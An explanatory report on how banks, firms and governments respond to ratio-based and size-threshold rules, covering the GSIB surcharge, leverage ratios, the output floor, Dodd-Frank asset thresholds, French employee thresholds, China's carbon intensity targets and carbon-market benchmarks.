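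Repo borrowing also falls at quarter-ends without disguised sales. In *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* (2015), Benjamin Munyan found that non-US banks withdrew an average of $170 billion from one large part of the American repo market at each quarter-end, about a tenth of that market. US banks doing similar business in the same market behaved differently because their regulators measured leverage using averages over the quarter, while European regulators used a quarter-end snapshot.

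The US surcharge for global systemically important banks (GSIBs) has the same weakness. It requires extra capital from the banks whose failure would do the most harm to the financial system, eight of which are American. The surcharge depends on a score, and the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) explains that many of the score's inputs are amounts outstanding on a single day, 31 December.

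The surcharge also rises in steps. Under the method US regulators designed for their own banks, it goes up by half a percentage point with every 100 points of score. A bank with a score of 232 and $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets can save $5 billion of required capital by lowering its score to 229 for one day.

Studies cited by the Federal Reserve found that some global systemically important banks (GSIBs), in the United States and abroad, report lower amounts at year-end than at other times. Trading always slows in late December, so a dip alone is weak evidence that banks are responding to the GSIB capital surcharge. But one of the studies found that US GSIBs cut their derivatives at year-end by more than other banks, which have the same holidays but don't face the surcharge. These cuts can also disrupt trading in some markets, which harms people outside the banks.

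### Relative and fixed scores for the largest banks

US regulators calculate a bank's GSIB score by two methods, and the bank must meet the higher of the two resulting capital surcharges. Method 1 divides each of the bank's amounts, such as its derivatives or its claims on foreigners, by the total for a group of large banks worldwide. Method 2 multiplies most of the same amounts by fixed numbers, which the Board based mainly on data for 2012 and 2013. The Board preferred fixed numbers so that a bank's score would depend on its own conduct and the bank could plan ahead.

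From the end of 2019 to the end of 2024, the combined method 2 scores of the eight American GSIBs rose 18 percent, while their method 1 scores fell 3 percent. The American banks had grown about as fast as their foreign peers, and inflation and growth had pushed up everyone's dollar amounts. The Federal Reserve, which calls systemic risk "inherently a relative concept", proposes to divide method 2's fixed numbers by 1.2 to offset the divergence, and to adjust them each year for growth in the American economy. Measured by the dollars of losses a failing bank would pass on, a bank that has grown along with the economy can do more damage than before, although the economy can also bear more.

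Method 2 also contains a true ratio, which the Federal Reserve wants to remove. The score for short-term borrowing from financial markets, which can vanish in a panic, is the weighted amount of that borrowing divided by risk-weighted assets and multiplied by 350. A bank with $150 billion of weighted borrowing and $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets scores 52.5. If its risk-weighted assets rise to $1,200 billion, the score drops to 43.75, even though its borrowing is unchanged and its balance sheet is riskier. A bank is unlikely to add risky assets just to lower this score, because each one raises its ordinary capital requirement. The Federal Reserve's proposal would score the amount of borrowing alone.

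### The case for keeping risk weights

Regulators could drop risk weights and require the same capital for every $100 of assets, but this would encourage banks to hold riskier assets. At a flat 5 percent, a bank needs $5 of capital for $100 of US Treasury bonds and $5 for $100 of loans to a failing retailer. The loans pay more, so a bank with little capital to spare will sell the bonds and make the loans. The Cato Institute summary likens the flat charge of the 1988 rules to a flat tax, which penalised banks for holding very safe assets. By 2000 economists had a large theoretical literature on how capital rules affect the risks banks choose. *Bank capital regulation in contemporary banking theory* (Santos, 2000) reviews this literature and proposals for redesigning the 1988 Accord.

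The incentive applies only to some banks. Suppose a regulator sets both a flat requirement of 5 percent of assets and a risk-based requirement of 10 percent of risk-weighted assets. If a bank's assets have an average risk weight of 50 percent, both rules require the same capital. If the average is 70 percent, the risk-based rule is stricter and the flat rule has no effect. If it is 30 percent, the flat rule is stricter, and the bank can take on riskier assets until the average reaches 50 percent without needing more capital.

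After US regulators finalized a stricter unweighted capital requirement for the largest banks in 2014, those banks moved into riskier, higher-yielding securities than comparable banks did, as Dong Beom Choi, Michael Holcomb and Donald Morgan showed in *Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage* (2020). The banks' overall risk did not rise, apparently because they also had more capital. Jonathan Acosta-Smith, Michael Grill and Jan Hannes Lang found a similar pattern in Europe, where an unweighted floor led the banks it constrained to take somewhat more risk, but their extra capital more than offset that risk.

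US regulators eased the unweighted capital requirement for the largest banks in a November 2025 rule. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in October 2026 that banks were using the extra room to hold more Treasuries (Campbell 2026, *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*). This is what one would expect if the flat charge had been discouraging safe assets, though Bowman is in charge of the policy and banks buy Treasuries for many reasons.

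Asli Demirgüç-Kunt, Enrica Detragiache and Ouarda Merrouche, however, found in *Bank Capital: Lessons from the Financial Crisis* (2013) that banks' share prices during the crisis were more closely related to unweighted capital than to the risk-weighted ratio. Investors seem to have put little trust in the weights. Few people now defend using either ratio alone, because a bank can gain by understating risk under a weighted minimum and by taking more risk under an unweighted one. A bank that has to meet both has less to gain from doing either.

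### What each repair blocks

The Basel Committee's later standards, known as Basel III, therefore kept the weighted ratio and added other limits. One is the unweighted floor, known internationally as the leverage ratio, which requires a bank's core capital to be at least 3 percent of its total exposure, and more for the largest banks. A bank cannot raise this ratio by under-reporting risk. Total exposure also includes many guarantees and commitments that are not on the balance sheet, some at a reduced rate, so moving assets to a conduit no longer removes them entirely from the measure. But a bank can still shrink its total exposure for a day, so it matters whether the regulator uses an average or a single day's figure.

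Averaging addresses only the timing of a bank's cuts. If a bank has $100 billion of derivatives on 245 business days and cuts them to $60 billion for the last five days of the year, a year-end snapshot shows $60 billion, while the daily average shows $99.2 billion. To lower the average much, the bank has to hold fewer derivatives for most of the year, which is a real change in its business. The Federal Reserve's proposal would average the GSIB inputs, using daily figures for the positions that are easiest to trade away and monthly figures for some others, because daily figures cost more to collect. The surcharge would also move in steps of a tenth of a percentage point rather than half a point, so a small cut in the score would lower the surcharge only slightly.

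The output floor limits how much a bank's models can reduce its risk-weighted assets, which must total at least 72.5 percent of what the regulator's standard weights would give. Suppose the standard weights give a bank $800 billion of risk-weighted assets and its models give $480 billion. The floor is $580 billion, so at a 10 percent requirement the bank needs $58 billion of capital instead of $48 billion. Once the bank reaches the floor, more optimistic risk estimates don't reduce its capital requirement any further.

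The floor is also a ratio, with the standard total as its denominator. That total depends on the crude weights that banks learned to exploit after 1988, so a bank on the floor has a reason to look for loans that are riskier than their standard weights imply. A bank whose models give it 85 percent of the standard total can still lower its estimates considerably before it reaches the floor. Because the floor applies to the whole bank, cautious estimates for some loans can offset a very low estimate for another group.

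| Repair | Assets moved off the balance sheet | Low estimates from models | Cuts on the reporting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | Blocks much of it, by counting guarantees | Blocks it | No effect, unless the regulator uses averages |
| Averaging over a period | No effect | No effect | Blocks most of it |
| 72.5% output floor | No effect | Limits the saving to 27.5% | No effect |

### US and EU rules in late 2026

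The United States already applies a stricter rule than the output floor to its largest banks, at least for loans. These banks must calculate their risk-based requirements twice, once with their own models and once with the standard weights, and meet the more demanding result, according to *Regulatory Capital* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. A bank's models can therefore raise its requirement above the standard one but not lower it.

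On 19 March 2026, the three federal banking regulators proposed replacing the double calculation with a single one. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) describes a common set of weights that vary with a mortgage's size relative to the house's value, a household's repayment history and a company's creditworthiness. Banks would no longer use their own models for credit risk or operational risk, such as fraud and failed systems, but could still use them for trading risk.

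Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework* notes that the US proposal departs from the international standard by omitting an output floor for trading risk, and that other countries might loosen their own rules in response. Begley and colleagues found that banks under-reported risk on their trading desks when they were short of capital. The proposal would, however, replace value at risk with a measure of the average loss on the worst days, and give regulators a standard method to use when a bank's model performs badly.

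Banks would also keep some judgement over the risk weights for loans. Since 2010 US law has barred regulators from using credit-rating agencies' ratings in their rules, so the bank decides whether a company is investment grade. That decision could now move $100 of loans from the left-hand column of the first table in this section to the right-hand one. A yes-or-no judgement gives a bank less room to adjust the result than a model that can produce any probability, and an examiner can check it loan by loan, but the bank has the same incentive to lower its risk-weighted assets.

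Together, the proposals would cut the common equity that the largest banks must hold by up to an estimated 4.8 percent, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Bowman told Congress on 1 December 2026 that the Federal Reserve expected to finish the rules shortly, but gave no date (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*). Until the rules take effect, the double calculation and the year-end snapshot both continue. The Basel Committee proposed averaging for GSIB scores worldwide in March 2024. In June 2026, in comments on the American proposal, the industry was still asking the Federal Reserve Board to wait for the Committee's decision on the international score.

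The EU kept the banks' models and is phasing in the output floor. The floor started at 50 percent in January 2025, rose to 55 percent in 2026, and will rise to 60 percent in 2027 and 72.5 percent in 2030. Temporary concessions for mortgages and for loans to companies without a credit rating last beyond 2030. In 2025 the European Commission postponed the accompanying rules on trading risk for a second time, to January 2027, partly so that European banks would not face them before American banks did. Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* lists the output floor, the GSIB surcharge and market risk among the points on which national rules still diverge.

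Because the EU floor rises slowly, the bank in the earlier example, whose models give 60 percent of the standard total, would not have to hold extra capital to meet it until 2028, when the floor rises to 65 percent.

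## Fixed size thresholds: US banks at $10 billion and French firms at 50 employees

Capital ratios apply to banks of every size, but many other US banking rules apply only once a bank's total assets reach a fixed dollar amount. A bank can avoid those rules by staying smaller. Total assets are harder to relabel than risk-weighted assets, so most of the evidence concerns banks that change how fast they grow.

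### The Dodd-Frank thresholds

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress's main response to the financial crisis, imposed extra rules on banks above two asset sizes. A bank above $10 billion had to run an annual stress test, which estimates its losses in a severe recession, and set up a risk committee with independent directors. It also came under the supervision of the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and the act capped the fees it could charge shops for debit-card payments. A bank above $50 billion also faced stricter capital and liquidity requirements and stress tests run by the Federal Reserve, and had to write a "living will", a plan for winding it up if it failed.

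In 2018 Congress raised the $50 billion threshold to $100 billion, as Davis Polk's *Final Tailoring Rules for U.S. Banking Organizations* (2019) describes. Regulators then divided the banks above $100 billion into categories, adding requirements at $250 billion and $700 billion and applying the strictest to the GSIBs. The $10 billion threshold stayed, but some of the duties it triggers changed.

The Federal Reserve adds up the assets of all a holding company's subsidiaries, so a company can't avoid the $10 billion threshold by splitting into smaller banks under one owner.

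### Counting banks on either side

The simplest way to measure bunching is to compare the number of firms just below a threshold with the number just above it. Hou and Warusawitharana (2018), in *Effects of fixed nominal thresholds for enhanced supervision*, counted US banks within 20 percent of each Dodd-Frank threshold, before the crisis and after the act. The table gives averages across quarters. The ratio column averages each quarter's ratio, so it differs slightly from the ratio of the other two columns.

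| Threshold | Period | Banks just below | Banks just above | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 2003–2006 | 10.5 | 8.8 | 1.2 |
| $10 billion | 2015–2017 | 22.6 | 8.1 | 3.3 |
| $50 billion | 2003–2006 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| $50 billion | 2015–2017 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

The number of banks just below $10 billion more than doubled, while the number just above hardly changed. At $25 billion, where no major rule began, the ratio of banks just below to banks just above was 1.4 in both periods. The evidence at $50 billion is much weaker because one or two mergers could have produced the result.

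Better evidence comes from what happened when the government moved the threshold. Siedlarek and Wang (2026), in *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks*, studied banks from 2016 to 2023. While the $50 billion rule was in force, about three quarters of their observations between $40 billion and $60 billion were below $50 billion. After the change, that share fell, and banks crossed $50 billion from below about twice as often. Banks began to bunch below $100 billion and, less clearly, below $250 billion. Under the new rules, five banks still passed $100 billion and four passed $250 billion, compared with four and two in the earlier part of the sample.

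### Slow growth, then an acquisition

Few banks that get close to $10 billion stay below it permanently. Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, identified 93 banks that had reached at least $8 billion before 2015. Only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016.

To see how the others crossed, they compared how growth changed after Dodd-Frank at banks near the threshold and at banks of other sizes. Banks approaching $10 billion grew more slowly, mainly by taking in deposits more slowly, then grew faster as they crossed, mainly by buying other banks. This makes sense if much of the cost comes at once, since a bank that only just crosses gains almost no extra business to cover it.

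Banks that kept themselves below the threshold earned a lower return on their assets, and the banks they later bought were larger and riskier than usual. *Bright Lines*, a policy brief by Nicoletti, Iselin and Ballew, reports that banks nearing $10 billion also paid more for their acquisitions. A threshold meant to put larger banks under closer supervision thus encouraged some banks to grow quickly through riskier deals.

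When Ballew and colleagues allowed for permanent differences between banks, the estimated effects stayed about the same size but were no longer statistically significant, so the evidence for this account is weaker than it may appear.

Researchers also disagree about how much the slower growth hurt borrowers. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below a threshold expanded their lending more slowly and charged higher interest rates. Their interest-rate evidence comes from syndicated loans, which several banks make together to one large borrower. Ballew and colleagues found no change in lending rates or in small-business lending, and concluded that banks cut back on buying securities instead, which would mean that borrowers lost little.

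Hou and Warusawitharana cite a study of the cap on debit-card fees in which Benjamin Kay, Mark Manuszak and Cindy Vojtech concluded that banks had not deliberately stayed under $10 billion to avoid it. Banks passed the lost income on to customers through higher fees on deposit accounts.

### Estimating a rule's cost from bunching

The amount of bunching also indicates how much a rule costs. A bank that would otherwise grow to $10.1 billion loses very little by stopping at $9.9 billion, so it may stop there even if the rule costs little. A bank that would otherwise grow to $15 billion loses much more by stopping at $9.9 billion, and will do so only if the rule is very expensive. As the cost of the rule rises, banks that would have grown further past the threshold also choose to stay below it, so bunching increases.

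Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, used a model based on this reasoning to infer the cost of regulation from the actual sizes of US banks. They estimated that the duties starting at $10 billion cost as much as a 0.41 percent tax on annual profits, and that those starting at $50 billion added another 0.11 percent. A $50 billion bank earning 1.6 percent on its assets makes $800 million a year, so both sets of duties together cost it $4.16 million a year, roughly the pay of 52 compliance officers.

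These are net costs, after subtracting any benefit a bank gets from complying, and they are much lower than banks' own estimates in surveys. The estimates rely on an assumption about what the distribution of bank sizes would have been without the act, but a different assumption gave similar results. The model also showed no cost at round numbers where no rule applied.

### French firms at 49 employees

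Many French labour laws have long applied only to firms with at least 50 employees. In the period economists have studied most, a firm with 50 employees had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff, and draw up a formal plan before laying off ten or more people. Among French manufacturers in 2000, a little over 400 reported 49 employees and about 160 reported 50.

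Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. Normally the number of firms falls with size along a nearly straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. The French data have a bulge just below 50 employees, and from 50 upwards there are fewer firms at every size than the pattern among smaller firms would predict. The bulge comes from firms that stopped growing at the threshold, while the shortfall suggests that firms well past 50 also hired fewer people than they otherwise would have.

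From these two departures, Garicano and colleagues estimated that the rules cost firms the same as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. They put the loss to the whole economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. Firms above the threshold want fewer workers, and some of the others become unemployed unless wages fall and other firms hire them. Workers lose most, and small firms gain because they can hire more cheaply.

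The estimated national loss depends heavily on the assumption about wages, and the bunching doesn't show which assumption is right. In a 2013 version of their paper, Garicano and colleagues put the loss below 1 percent of GDP with flexible wages and above 5 percent with rigid ones.

Some firms may also have reported 49 employees while employing more. The figures above come from tax returns, on which firms stated their own headcount, whereas French social-security records list each worker separately. In a 2010 study for the national statistics office, Claire-Lise Ceci-Renaud and Paul-Antoine Chevalier found that the bunching was much weaker in the social-security records. Some of the gap arises because the two sources count part-time and temporary staff differently, but Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and Vladimir Pecheu have since argued that under-reporting explains a large part of it.

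A firm that employs 55 people but reports 49 has not reduced its output, so an estimate that treats it as a smaller firm overstates the economic loss. Its workers, however, go without the works council they are legally entitled to. Under-reporting is harder for a US bank near $10 billion, which has auditors and examiners and files detailed accounts every quarter.

### Whether bunching counts against fixed thresholds

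Supporters of a fixed threshold can reply that bunching proves only that a rule is expensive, and that an expensive rule may still be worth having. The evidence supports the first claim, since Alvero and colleagues found that bunching fell sharply after Congress relaxed the rules in 2018. Siedlarek and Wang regard some bunching as the expected result of deliberately stricter rules for larger banks.

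A cost makes firms bunch below a threshold when it arrives all at once at that size. If every bank paid 0.52 percent of its profits, whatever its size, no bank would gain anything by stopping at $49.9 billion. How much this matters depends on whether risk also jumps at the threshold. A bank with $10.1 billion of assets is hardly riskier than one with $9.9 billion, so the public gains almost no safety when a bank stays below $10 billion. *How Arbitrary Thresholds Distort Financial Markets* (2026), from a think tank critical of much regulation, accepts thresholds that regulators have matched to measurable risks, but objects that regulators use asset size as a stand-in for risk without enough evidence.

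The best argument for fixed thresholds is that they are hard to game without losing business. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* says asset thresholds are objective and leave little room for regulatory arbitrage, but warns of "cliff" effects at the line. A bank that stays under $10 billion has to turn away business, whereas the securities subsidiaries of the 1990s could triple their allowance by moving a government-bond desk from one company to another. The wider damage from US bunching also looks small. Alvero and colleagues estimate that it is equivalent to a 0.02 percent tax on the output of firms that depend on banks for credit. The French losses are far larger, even under the most favourable assumption.

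### Averaging and phase-ins

The Federal Reserve generally measures a bank's size for these rules as the average of four quarters. A bank that holds $10.4 billion for three quarters would have to fall below $8.8 billion in the fourth to bring its average under $10 billion. If only the last quarter counted, a cut of slightly more than $0.4 billion would be enough. Averaging does not prevent a bank from staying under the threshold by growing slowly all year.

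Some rules are more forgiving. The Community Reinvestment Act requires banks to serve the areas where they take deposits, but treats small banks more lightly. According to the FDIC, the agency that insures bank deposits, a bank counts as small in 2026 if its assets were below $1.649 billion on either 31 December 2024 or 31 December 2025.

A 2019 French law introduced a longer delay. Several duties, including profit-sharing, now apply only after a firm has had at least 50 employees for five calendar years in a row, though the works council follows a separate rule. The delay gives a growing firm time to prepare, but a single year below 50 restarts the count, so a firm in its fifth year has a strong reason to finish at 49.

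Phasing in duties by size reduces the jump in costs at a threshold. At the profit rate that Alvero and colleagues used, the duties at $10 billion cost a bank of that size about $656,000 a year. If that cost instead rose evenly between $10 billion and $15 billion, each additional $100 million of assets would add about $13,000, and few banks would stay smaller to save that. Many duties are harder to phase in, because a bank either runs a stress test or doesn't. The 2019 rules did it partly by varying frequency, with Federal Reserve stress tests every two years from $100 billion and every year from $250 billion. Bunching is weaker at $250 billion, where banks mostly face tighter versions of rules they already follow, than at $100 billion, where new requirements begin.

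### Indexing and the current US proposals

Inflation and growth distort fixed dollar thresholds, as they did the GSIB scores. In *Supervision and regulation*, Bowman (2026) told Congress in June that small, low-risk banks cross thresholds simply by growing with the economy. Marsh and Jacobs found that banks grew mainly through mergers before the pandemic, but inflation has played a greater part since.

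US regulators already index some thresholds. One of them determines the dividend a bank receives on its shares in its regional Federal Reserve Bank. It started at $10 billion in 2015 and has risen with the GDP price index to $13.18 billion for 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Fed Bumps Bank Dividend Cutoff to $13 Billion*. The Dodd-Frank threshold is still $10 billion.

Regulators disagree about which index to use. Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, argued in a Federal Reserve (2026) statement that bank size thresholds should follow nominal GDP, which includes both inflation and real growth, because a bank's importance depends on its size relative to the economy. If prices rise 2.5 percent a year and nominal GDP rises 5 percent, a $10 billion threshold grows in ten years to $12.8 billion when indexed to prices and $16.3 billion when indexed to nominal GDP. A $9 billion bank that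 grew at the same rate as the economy would then have $14.7 billion in assets, which is above the price-indexed threshold but below the GDP-indexed one.

Indexing a fixed threshold to GDP turns it into a ratio whose denominator is the size of the economy, which no bank can inflate. A bank just under the threshold can also grow as fast as the economy without crossing it. This removes much of the reason to hold back growth, although requirements still jump at the threshold.

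The starting year affects an indexed threshold as much as the choice of index does. Applying GDP growth since the last update would raise the Federal Reserve's large-bank thresholds by 41.8 percent at once, according to *Bowman's GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%*. The $100 billion threshold would become about $142 billion, and Synchrony and Flagstar would drop out of the large-bank group. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed raising a $10 billion threshold in its insurance pricing to $30 billion, which would reclassify 76 banks as small (Seay 2026). The FDIC says it aims to preserve the threshold in real terms, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Inflation alone doesn't explain a tripling, since US consumer prices were last a third of their present level in the 1980s.

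The Federal Reserve is drafting a proposal to update the fixed-dollar thresholds in its own regulations every five years, Bowman said in December testimony covered by EconoTimes. Agencies can't change amounts that Congress set in statute, so an earlier FDIC indexing plan left those out (American Banker, *FDIC proposes indexing thresholds, rescinds Biden ILC rule*). Senator Katie Britt planned a bill in September to index bank thresholds, according to *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill* (Williams, 2026). Without legislation, the $10 billion thresholds in Dodd-Frank, where researchers have found the clearest bunching, will not change.

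## Emissions per unit: China's carbon intensity targets and Japan's weight-based car standards

China's main climate target limits carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of GDP. If regulators indexed bank size thresholds to GDP, no bank could inflate the denominator. The Chinese government, however, compiles the figures for both GDP and emissions and also has to meet the target. Other climate rules limit emissions per megawatt-hour of electricity or per unit of fuel, and Japan has long let heavier cars burn more fuel per kilometre. All of these rules allow more emissions when the comparison quantity, such as GDP or car weight, is larger.

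### A charge on emissions and a subsidy to output

Holland, Hughes and Knittel (2009) worked out the consequences for a low carbon fuel standard, a rule that California was then designing. It limits the average emissions per unit of energy in the fuel that a company sells. Let the company sell G units of gasoline, which emit g each, and E units of ethanol, which emit e each. If s is the standard, the company must keep

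(gG + eE) / (G + E) ≤ s

Multiplying out gives

gG + eE ≤ sG + sE

The right-hand side is the company's emissions allowance, and it grows with output. Every unit of fuel earns s units of permitted emissions, whichever fuel it is. Now let λ be the extra profit that the company could make if the regulator permitted one more unit of emissions. The company makes the most money by producing each fuel up to the point where

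price = cost of one more unit + λ × (that fuel's emissions per unit) − λs

The second term on the right works like a tax on carbon and the third like a subsidy for output. Suppose gasoline emits 100, ethanol emits 50, the standard is 80 and λ is 10 cents. The company in effect pays $10 and receives $8 on each unit of gasoline, a net cost of $2. On each unit of ethanol it pays $5 and receives $8, a net gain of $3. The company therefore gains by selling more ethanol, even though ethanol emits carbon.

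Total emissions can therefore rise while the average falls. The table shows two ways a company can lower its average from 90 to 80.

| | Gasoline | Ethanol | Total energy | Total emissions | Emissions per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the standard | 80 | 20 | 100 | 9,000 | 90 |
| Replace gasoline with ethanol | 60 | 40 | 100 | 8,000 | 80 |
| Keep the gasoline and add ethanol | 80 | 53.3 | 133.3 | 10,667 | 80 |

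A real company would do some of each. Holland and colleagues proved that emissions can rise if supply and demand respond much more strongly for the cleaner fuel than for the dirtier one. Emissions can also rise if the standard is lax, because the subsidy per unit of ethanol is then larger than the charge per unit of gasoline.

This is only a possibility. In their simulations of a nationwide American standard, emissions fell across a broad range of assumptions, in one case by 45 percent for a 10 percent cut in intensity. The bigger problem was cost, which ranged from $307 to $2,272 for each tonne avoided by a 10 percent cut. A version that achieved the same reduction but divided current emissions by past energy production cost $60 to $868 per tonne. Under that version, selling more fuel earns a company no extra allowance because it can't change its past production, so the rule works like a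 fixed cap. Under the ordinary standard, driving less and sharing cars cut emissions but don't help a fuel company comply.

The same reasoning applies wherever a regulator limits a rate but cares about a total. Holland and colleagues point to South African schools, which came under political pressure over their exam pass rates. After 1997 the pass rate rose while the number of passes fell slightly, so fewer pupils must have sat the exam.

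### China's targets and their results

At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, China pledged to cut its carbon intensity by 40 to 45 percent between 2005 and 2020. It later pledged a cut of 60 to 65 percent by 2030, and in 2021 raised that to more than 65 percent. Its five-year plans set interim targets, each measured from the final year of the previous plan.

| Five-year plan | Target cut in carbon intensity | Official result |
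|---|---|---|
| 12th, 2011–2015 | 17% | About 20% |
| 13th, 2016–2020 | 18% | 18.8% |
| 14th, 2021–2025 | 18% | 12.4% by the annual reports, 17.7% after a change of definition |
| 15th, 2026–2030 | 17% | The target for 2026 alone is 3.8% |

None of these targets limits total emissions. If GDP grows by a share g and intensity falls by a share c, emissions end up at (1 + g)(1 − c) times their starting level. China's GDP grew by about 30 percent during the 14th plan, so emissions could have risen by about 6.6 percent even if China had achieved the full 18 percent cut in intensity.

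By most accounts, China was going to miss the full cut. Dialogue Earth's *Will China fulfil its key climate pledge?* attributes this to exceptionally slow progress from 2020 to 2023, when the government's Covid-19 stimulus favoured manufacturing, including the most energy-intensive industries such as steel. In September 2025 the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, acknowledged that the intensity targets had become "more challenging", citing the pandemic and trade tensions. Six months later the 15th plan reported a fall of 17.7 percent, almost exactly on target.

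### Changing what counts as emissions

Most of the improvement came from changing how emissions, the numerator, are counted. Myllyvirta (2026) explains in *China's new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions* that, until 2026, outsiders could reproduce the official intensity figures from published data on coal, oil and gas. The old count included fossil fuels that chemical plants use as raw material but left out carbon dioxide from industrial processes, such as the chemical reaction that turns limestone into cement.

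A note in the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* for 2025 defines carbon intensity as covering emissions from "energy activities and industrial production". The bureau had not specified any sources in earlier years, according to Energy Connects' *China Sets Cautious Climate Target as Carbon Deadline Looms*. Myllyvirta takes the new wording to include process emissions and exclude raw-material use.

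Both changes make China's progress on carbon intensity look better. The bureau added emissions from cement, whose output fell 30 percent between 2020 and 2025 as construction slumped, and removed the use of fossil fuels as raw materials, which grew by about 13 percent a year.

Myllyvirta estimated the size of the effect by calculating emissions growth from the fall in intensity and the growth in GDP. The old figures imply that China's emissions rose by 14 percent over the five years, and the new ones imply 7 percent. The difference is about 730 million tonnes a year, as much as Germany emits.

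| Growth in China's annual emissions, 2020–2025 | Million tonnes of CO2 |
|---|---|
| Old definition | 1,430 |
| New definition, as Myllyvirta reconstructs it from industry data | 1,070 |
| New definition, as the official figures imply | 690 |

The change of scope therefore explains roughly half the gap and leaves about 380 million tonnes unexplained. Plastics and other products can store carbon, but they would have needed to store an extra 500 million tonnes for the figures to add up, and Myllyvirta finds that the reported output of major chemical products explains only about 110 million. He concludes that the official count either excludes some emissions or fails to monitor them. Ryna Cui of the University of Maryland, who was not involved in the analysis, cautions that limited data make the change hard to verify. She thinks the coverage of China's goals is improving, but that changing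 definitions between setting a target and checking it leaves "room for manipulation".

Chinese officials have said little about the redefinition. Li Gao, a vice minister of ecology and environment, presented the 17.7 percent figure at a press conference in October 2026. Xinhua's *China makes significant progress in climate action, charts green path* (2026) reports the press conference without mentioning a change of method. Chai Qimin, a researcher at the government's national climate strategy centre, told Jiang Xiaoping and Zhao Yingchen (2026) of the state broadcaster that China had met the targets of the three previous plans and that the government had derived the new 17 percent target from the 2030 pledge.

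Three energy specialists defend the redefinition more fully in Dialogue Earth's *China's new carbon-intensity measure has not changed its climate pledges*. They argue that cement and steel plants now face a binding limit on emissions that the five-year plans used to ignore. Cleaner electricity can't remove these emissions, so cutting them takes different materials, lower output or carbon capture. Adding cement while the industry is shrinking also locks in the reduction, since any rebound would now count against the target. They also say the redefinition can't make the 2030 pledge easier, because China reports progress on that pledge to the United Nations through a separate greenhouse gas inventory.

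These are good arguments for using the new definition from 2026 to 2030, when the start and end of the period will be on the same basis. They are weaker for the 14th plan, because the government set its target under the old definition. The specialists concede that the timing makes the result look closer to the target, and they estimate that carbon intensity fell 13 to 15 percent on the old basis, well short of the 18 percent target.

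How much further China must cut carbon intensity to meet its 2030 pledge depends on which basis the inventory follows. Official figures put intensity in 2020 at 48.4 percent below its 2005 level. If it then fell by 12.4 percent, China needs a further cut of about 23 percent by 2030 to reach 65 percent, but if it fell by 17.7 percent, the further cut is about 18 percent. If GDP grows by 4.5 percent a year, the larger cut would require emissions to fall by about 4 percent, while the smaller one would let them rise by about 3 percent. China's next report to the United Nations, due by the end of 2026, should clarify the method.

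### Revising GDP

The denominator, GDP, can also change. A 2024 Chinese government work plan puts the National Bureau of Statistics, which already compiles GDP, in charge of national and provincial carbon accounts. The bureau revises GDP after each economic census, when it finds businesses that its regular surveys missed. In December 2024 it raised its GDP figure for 2023 by 2.7 percent.

A GDP revision changes the measured fall in carbon intensity only if it changes measured growth over the period. If statisticians raised 2025 GDP by 2.7 percent, a 12.4 percent fall since 2020 would become 14.7 percent, but it would stay at 12.4 percent if they also raised 2020 GDP by 2.7 percent. The bureau normally revises earlier years as well, so the effect is usually smaller than the headline revision, and finding uncounted firms is a routine part of statistical work. But a government with an intensity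 target benefits whenever revisions raise GDP by a larger percentage in recent years than in earlier ones, and outsiders can't easily check the census.

### Benchmarks in the national carbon market

The output subsidy matters little for the national target, because a country does not grow its economy in order to emit more, but it matters much more for a power plant. China opened a national carbon market in 2021, in which each plant must hand over one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. The government gave each plant free allowances equal to its output multiplied by a benchmark, whereas a conventional cap-and-trade system fixes the total number of allowances in advance. For 2019 and 2020, the first years the market covered, the benchmark was 0.877 tonnes per megawatt-hour for conventional coal units above 300 megawatts and 0.979 for those of 300 megawatts or less.

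The incentive is the same as under the fuel standard, with a market price in place of λ. Allowances averaged about 62 yuan in 2025, based on the statistics bureau's trading totals. At that price and the original benchmark, a large coal unit that emits 0.85 tonnes per megawatt-hour needs 52.7 yuan of allowances for each extra megawatt-hour but receives 54.4 yuan of them, so it gains 1.7 yuan. Under a fixed cap, the same megawatt-hour would cost it 52.7 yuan. A less efficient unit that emits 0.95 tonnes would lose 4.5 yuan per megawatt-hour, compared with 58.9 yuan under a cap.

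The benchmark fully rewards both plants for burning less coal per megawatt-hour but gives them almost no reason to sell fewer megawatt-hours. Wind and solar farms receive nothing from the scheme, so it shifts generation from less efficient coal plants to more efficient ones more than away from coal. It also raises electricity prices less than a cap would, which made it easier to introduce.

China extended its carbon market to cement, steel and aluminium in 2025, according to Climate Action Tracker's *Policies & action*. Xinhua reported in October 2026 that the market now covers about 8.3 billion tonnes, more than 65 percent of the country's carbon dioxide emissions. The government wants emissions per unit of product in the covered industries to fall by about 3 percent between 2025 and 2030.

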